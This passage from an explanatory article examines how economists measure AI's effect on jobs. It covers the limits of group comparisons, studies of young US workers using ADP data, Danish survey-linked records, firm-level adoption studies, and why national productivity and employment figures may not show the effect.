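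The calculation assumes that, without AI, both groups would have changed by the same percentage. If the insurers had overhired during the pandemic and would have cut 8 percent of their staff anyway, AI accounts for only 20 of the lost jobs. Nobody can observe what would have happened without AI, so researchers check whether the two groups moved together in the years before it arrived. That check would miss anything else that began to affect the groups differently at the same time as AI, and interest rates began to rise at nearly the same time.

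The method also goes wrong when AI affects the comparison group. Suppose insurers and builders would each employ 1,000 people without AI. If AI leads 100 people to become builders instead of working in insurance, the insurers have 900 employees and the builders 1,100. The gap between the two groups' changes in headcount is 20 percentage points, though total employment hasn't changed. If AI reduces staff by the same percentage in both groups, the gap is zero.

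### Young Americans in exposed jobs

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, applied this kind of comparison to occupations, using records of millions of American workers from the payroll company ADP. In their August 2026 revision, which uses data up to June, they found no widespread job loss across the economy. But employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19 percent lower than it would have been if it had kept pace with less exposed occupations. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

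The 19 percent measures how far young people's employment in the more exposed occupations fell relative to their employment in other occupations, not the proportion of young workers who lost their jobs. According to a footnote in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), a summary of the revision, young people's employment fell about 11 percent in the more exposed occupations and grew about 10 percent in the others between November 2022 and June 2026. Roughly half of the gap therefore comes from growth in the comparison group, and some of that growth may be young people who would otherwise have taken an exposed job. Most of the adjustment came from employers hiring fewer young people, not from dismissals.

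Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested several rival explanations. The gap remained when they excluded technology companies and computer occupations, and when they accounted for remote work and each job's sensitivity to interest rates. It kept widening long after rates had peaked, from 15 percent in July 2025 to 19 percent in June 2026. High interest rates would also not obviously explain why employment fell most in occupations where people use AI mainly to automate tasks, but was flat or rising where they use it mainly to help them work.

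Brynjolfsson and colleagues also report some checks that were less reassuring. The gap shrinks when they account for education, and some of it appeared before generative AI was in wide use. It is larger in the ADP data than in national surveys. The estimates that allow for each firm's overall hiring now depend more on the exact method. They call their results descriptive and don't claim that AI caused the whole gap.

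AI has probably reduced hiring of young people in some occupations, but it is much less clear by how much. Government records provide some evidence of a reduction. Silicon Canals reports that an April 2026 Census Bureau working paper compared groups of industries and states, and found early-career employment 12 percent lower in the group most exposed to AI ten quarters after ChatGPT's release.

### Denmark

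Denmark has unusually good data because researchers can link surveys to government records of earnings and hours worked. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 exposed occupations, including software development and customer support. The study compared workers and workplaces that had adopted AI chatbots with those that had not. It also used differences in whether employers encouraged staff to use chatbots. Users saved an average of 3 percent of their time, and the study found no effect on earnings or hours.

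*Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026), the revised version of *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, rules out effects larger than 2 percent two years after ChatGPT's release. By then most employers in these occupations had some form of chatbot program, and new tasks such as checking AI's output were common. According to the University of Chicago's summary of the earlier version, the result also held for early-career jobs and for workplaces that had invested heavily.

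The Danish results seem to directly contradict the American ones. Timing explains some of the difference, because the Danish data stop around the end of 2024, before AI agents could do much office work. But the American gap had reached 15 percent by July 2025, so a good part of it probably opened during the period the Danish data cover.

A better explanation is that Humlum and Vestergaard's Danish study compares AI users with nonusers within exposed occupations, while Brynjolfsson and colleagues' American study compares exposed occupations with others. If all employers of programmers, including those that haven't adopted AI, hired fewer juniors because they expected AI to improve, the American comparison would pick up the drop and the Danish one would miss it. But if high interest rates reduced hiring of all programmers, the drop could look like an effect of AI in the American comparison,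 though not in the Danish one. Both sets of results could be accurate, and together they don't show which of these happened.

### Firms that adopt AI

Firm-level studies can measure both staff and output, so they are better suited to showing how AI changes the number of staff needed per unit of output. But successful firms are more likely to adopt AI, so it is hard to tell whether AI caused their results. *AI Adoption, Productivity and Employment* (Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2026) deals with this by matching European firms with similar American ones. It uses the rate of AI adoption among the American matches to predict whether a European firm would adopt AI, independently of how well that firm was doing. The study covers more than 12,000 firms and finds that AI raised output per worker by about 4 percent, with no sign of a fall in employment.

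If that is right, a typical adopter needed about 4 percent fewer people for each unit of output, but it grew and dismissed nobody. Revenue per employee would rise at such a firm, even though just as many employees could refuse an order as before. However, the study's survey asked about data analytics and AI together, mostly before AI agents were in use, so it may be weak evidence about a company that hands whole jobs to AI.

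*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed almost 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 70 percent of their firms used AI, but more than 80 percent reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. The executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 percent and cut employment by 0.7 percent over the next three years. They answered before most of 2026's progress in AI agents, so these forecasts may already be too low. Executives also can't easily tell how many people their firms would have hired without AI.

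### What national figures could detect

About a quarter of American businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures that Fortune reported in December 2026. The 70 percent in *Firm Data on AI* is higher partly because the Census counts a two-person bakery the same as Walmart, and large firms are more likely to use AI. The wording of the survey question also affects the rate. When the Bureau began asking in late 2025 about AI used in any business function, rather than only to produce goods and services, the rate jumped from around 10 percent to more than 17 percent.

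Companies can also use AI without gaining much from it. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, 37 percent of companies reported some effect on operating profit, a share that had not grown. AI is unlikely to be the main reason for lower headcount at most companies if nearly two-thirds of them saw no effect on profit.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November that output per hour rose 2.1 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2026. That is faster than the average of about 1.5 percent a year between 2007 and 2019, but at the low end of the range for the past two years, so growth has not obviously accelerated as more businesses have started using AI.

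This is weak evidence that AI has had no effect, because productivity growth is so erratic. In a typical year it differs from its average by roughly 1.3 percentage points. As a rule of thumb, a change stands out from this noise only if it exceeds

2 × 1.3 / √(number of years)

AI would therefore have to add 2.6 percentage points to productivity growth for the effect to be visible in national figures after one year, or about 1.2 points a year for it to be visible after five. The executives surveyed in *Firm Data on AI* expected AI to add about half a point a year. At that rate, the effect would take about 27 years to become visible. An effect as large as some AI researchers expect would be obvious within a year or two.

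AI's effect on employment may be too small to detect in national job counts. In early 2026, economists at Goldman Sachs estimated that AI was reducing American job growth by 5,000 to 10,000 jobs a month, according to The Star. The margin of error on the official monthly change is more than 100,000. Workers aged 22 to 25 hold about 8 percent of American jobs, and those in the occupations more exposed to AI hold perhaps 3 percent. If employment in this smaller group fell by 11 percent, as in the ADP data, total employment would fall by about a third of 1 percent, even if none of those affected found other work.

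Detailed records can reveal much smaller effects. The Danish study could have detected a change of just over 2 percent in hours or earnings, but its evidence from two years after ChatGPT's release wasn't published until March 2026, more than a year later. ADP's data are available much sooner, but they come from a sample that doesn't fully match the national workforce. Brynjolfsson and colleagues published June's figures in the middle of August, and the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard* now updates the main results every month.

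Firms can also take years to act on what AI makes possible. Block cut 40 percent of its jobs in one announcement. A company that loses 10 percent of its staff each year to retirement and better offers, and doesn't replace them, takes about five years to shrink as much. It announces no layoffs, and in the first year its headcount looks much like that of a company having a bad year.
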